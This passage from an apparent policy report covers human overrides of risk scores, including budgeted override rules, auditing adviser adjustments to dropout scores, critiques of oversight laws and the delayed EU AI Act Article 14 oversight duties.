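A cap on the size of adjustments does the most harm when someone has a decisive fact. If a signed job contract raises a student's true risk from 40% to 90%, a counsellor with a 10-point cap can raise the score only to 50%. That adjustment removes about a third of the avoidable squared error (from 0.25 to 0.16). In the sales records, large changes tended to be the useful ones. A size cap would block them, but a limit on the number of overrides would still allow them.

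Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, a caseworker assigns scarce places in transitional housing, normally to the neediest household. An override gives the place to a household that would benefit more. She has K overrides for T periods, and should use one only if the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

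where τ is the number of periods left, including this one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit she can expect from then on. The difference is what an override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose a caseworker can override the algorithm once in two weeks, and each week there is a 50% chance that an override would help. If a helpful override always adds 10 points to a household's chance of staying housed, saving it for the second week is worth 5 points on average, so she should take a 10-point gain in the first week. If instead nine out of ten helpful overrides add 4 points and the tenth adds 64, the average gain is still 10 and saving the override is still worth 5, so she should pass up a 4-point gain in the first week. Multiplying every gain by ten would not change either decision. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, how often she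 should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

They compared this with placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers had no formal cap and no algorithm to override. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and treated departures from it as overrides. If the tree predicted housing for a household, caseworkers were less likely to send it to a shelter when more households had recently left transitional housing. The odds fell by 19% for each one-standard-deviation increase in these exits. Overrides were more common on Mondays and in October, when the fiscal year begins, but staffing and the mix of cases could explain this.

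The study did not measure whether households did better, so it can't show that a cap on overrides improves decisions. Pokharel and colleagues also assume that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would achieve. An adviser who often sees exceptions that aren't real doesn't have that knowledge. A cap would help her only if she felt surer about the real exceptions than the false ones. It could also be unfair to a student whose crisis came in May, after her adviser had used up the year's overrides.

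### Rating the fact and letting a formula combine it

A college can ask an adviser how far the score should move to account for what it leaves out, rather than asking for her own forecast. The college then uses a formula to set how much weight her answer gets. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this method in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They prove that it gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast if people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers support the theory.

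Asking an adviser for only her adjustment to the score works better than asking for her full forecast because it leaves out her errors in reading facts the score already uses. Suppose her private information justifies adjustments with a standard deviation of 5 points. Her judgement of its importance adds random error with a standard deviation of 5, and her reading of the records adds error with a standard deviation of 10. If a formula subtracts the score from her full forecast, the difference has a variance of 25 + 25 + 100 = 150, of which only 25 comes from her private information. The best weight for that difference is 25/150, or one-sixth, and the formula gains one-sixth of what her information could add. If she gives only the adjustment, the variance is 25 + 25 = 50, so the best weight is one-half and the formula gains half.

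If she read the records with perfect consistency, the two methods would do equally well. Setting the weight also requires data on past adjustments and outcomes. A single weight has the same weakness as mixing forecasts in fixed proportions. A weight of one-half, for example, would cut the 50-point adjustment that a job contract deserves to 25 points. Separate weights for different kinds of fact would help, but the college would need enough cases of each kind to set them.

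### An audit of overrides

To find out whether adjustments help, a college has to log the score, the adviser's forecast, her reason, the action she took and the outcome. It needs the same records for students whose scores nobody changed.

| Adviser's decision | Students | Average forecast | Students who left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the score | 100 | 60% | 56 | 56% |
| Left it alone | 400 | 40% | 180 | 45% |
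| Lowered it | 100 | 25% | 41 | 41% |

Students whose scores advisers raised left the college 16 points more often than the score predicted. The score was also 5 points too low for students whose scores advisers didn't change, so the difference between the two groups is 11 points. The increases still made the forecasts much more accurate. Students whose scores advisers lowered left only 4 points less often than those whose scores they didn't change, although the advisers had cut their forecasts by 15 points. The college should probably raise the score for everyone and ask for stronger reasons before a cut. The 11-point and 4-point differences each have a margin of error of about 11 points, so even 100 adjustments of each kind give only a rough answer.

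The comparison would be misleading if a higher forecast also brought a student more help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a bail trial in Utah. In cases where the judge did not see the risk score and the score recommended release, 9.8% of the people the judge released were rearrested, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted riskier people, but bail may also have prevented some crimes or led to others. Imai and colleagues warn that raw rates like these can't show how often the judges were right. A college should therefore compare students who received the same help or, where it can, use a lottery to decide which overrides take effect.

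### How many cases before a record means anything?

The bail records offer some indirect support for giving more freedom to people whose past overrides were right, since judges who did well in their earlier cases tended to do well later. But one adviser's record can easily reflect luck. If 45% of similar students leave, an adviser with no private information who marks ten of them as high-risk has about a 10% chance of being right about at least seven. In a college with 20 such advisers, about two would do this well by chance.

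The next table shows how many raised scores a college would need for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance threshold, that an adviser's choices are better than random. These numbers hold if the 45% rate is well established and all the students get the same help.

| True share who leave among students she picks | Overrides needed | Years at 10 overrides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 2 |
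| 65% | 47 | 5 |
| 55% | about 190 | 19 |
| 50% | about 780 | 78 |

A few dozen cases can therefore be enough to identify an exceptional adviser, but not a moderately good one. Most advisers will have changed jobs before their records are long enough for that. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, even around 600 cases per judge were too few.

Pooling cases by reason is more practical. Twenty advisers who each make ten overrides a year produce 200 cases annually. If most of these involve two or three kinds of fact, the college can find out within a few years which kinds justify changing the score. It can then give all advisers more freedom to change the score when they have such a fact.

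### Can an override rule excuse a bad tool?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people generally can't provide the protection these policies promise, so the policies make flawed tools look safe. The policies also shift the blame from the agency that chose the tool to the employee who used it.

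The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending, at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that the score serves no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it raises the concerns about accuracy and due process that worried the court. In Detroit, after a facial-recognition error led to a wrongful arrest, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

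Under European and British guidance, a decision may count as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. An agency could then encourage overrides, whether or not they are right, to show that its oversight is real, while a cap on overrides would discourage them.

One reply is that Green's evidence applies less to people who have facts the tool lacks, and the child-protection staff in Allegheny County and Colorado seem to have used such facts well. Green recommends improving or abandoning a tool that needs many overrides. That is sensible when a fault affects many people, but even a good tool will occasionally miss an unusual fact that changes one person's risk, and abandoning the tool would lose its benefits for everyone else.

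The reply doesn't answer the point about responsibility. An agency can't defend a bad tool by saying that someone was free to override it unless the agency can show that people override it well. Green would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This would take time and might delay useful tools, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the tool and has the records to test it.

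### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies heavily on human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
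- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

These duties depend on the system's risks and how people use it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record reasons for overrides or test whether overrides improve decisions. It covers the risk of trusting a system too much but not the risk of overruling it too often, which was the more common problem in the probation records. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it can also cause automation bias.

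These rules were due to apply to high-risk uses in education from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for education, recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The rules will generally cover systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

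Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a school will count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the category as systems that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their working life, and gives exam scoring as an example. A score that decides college admission seems to fit, but a dropout score that only helps a counsellor decide whom to call first is harder to classify.
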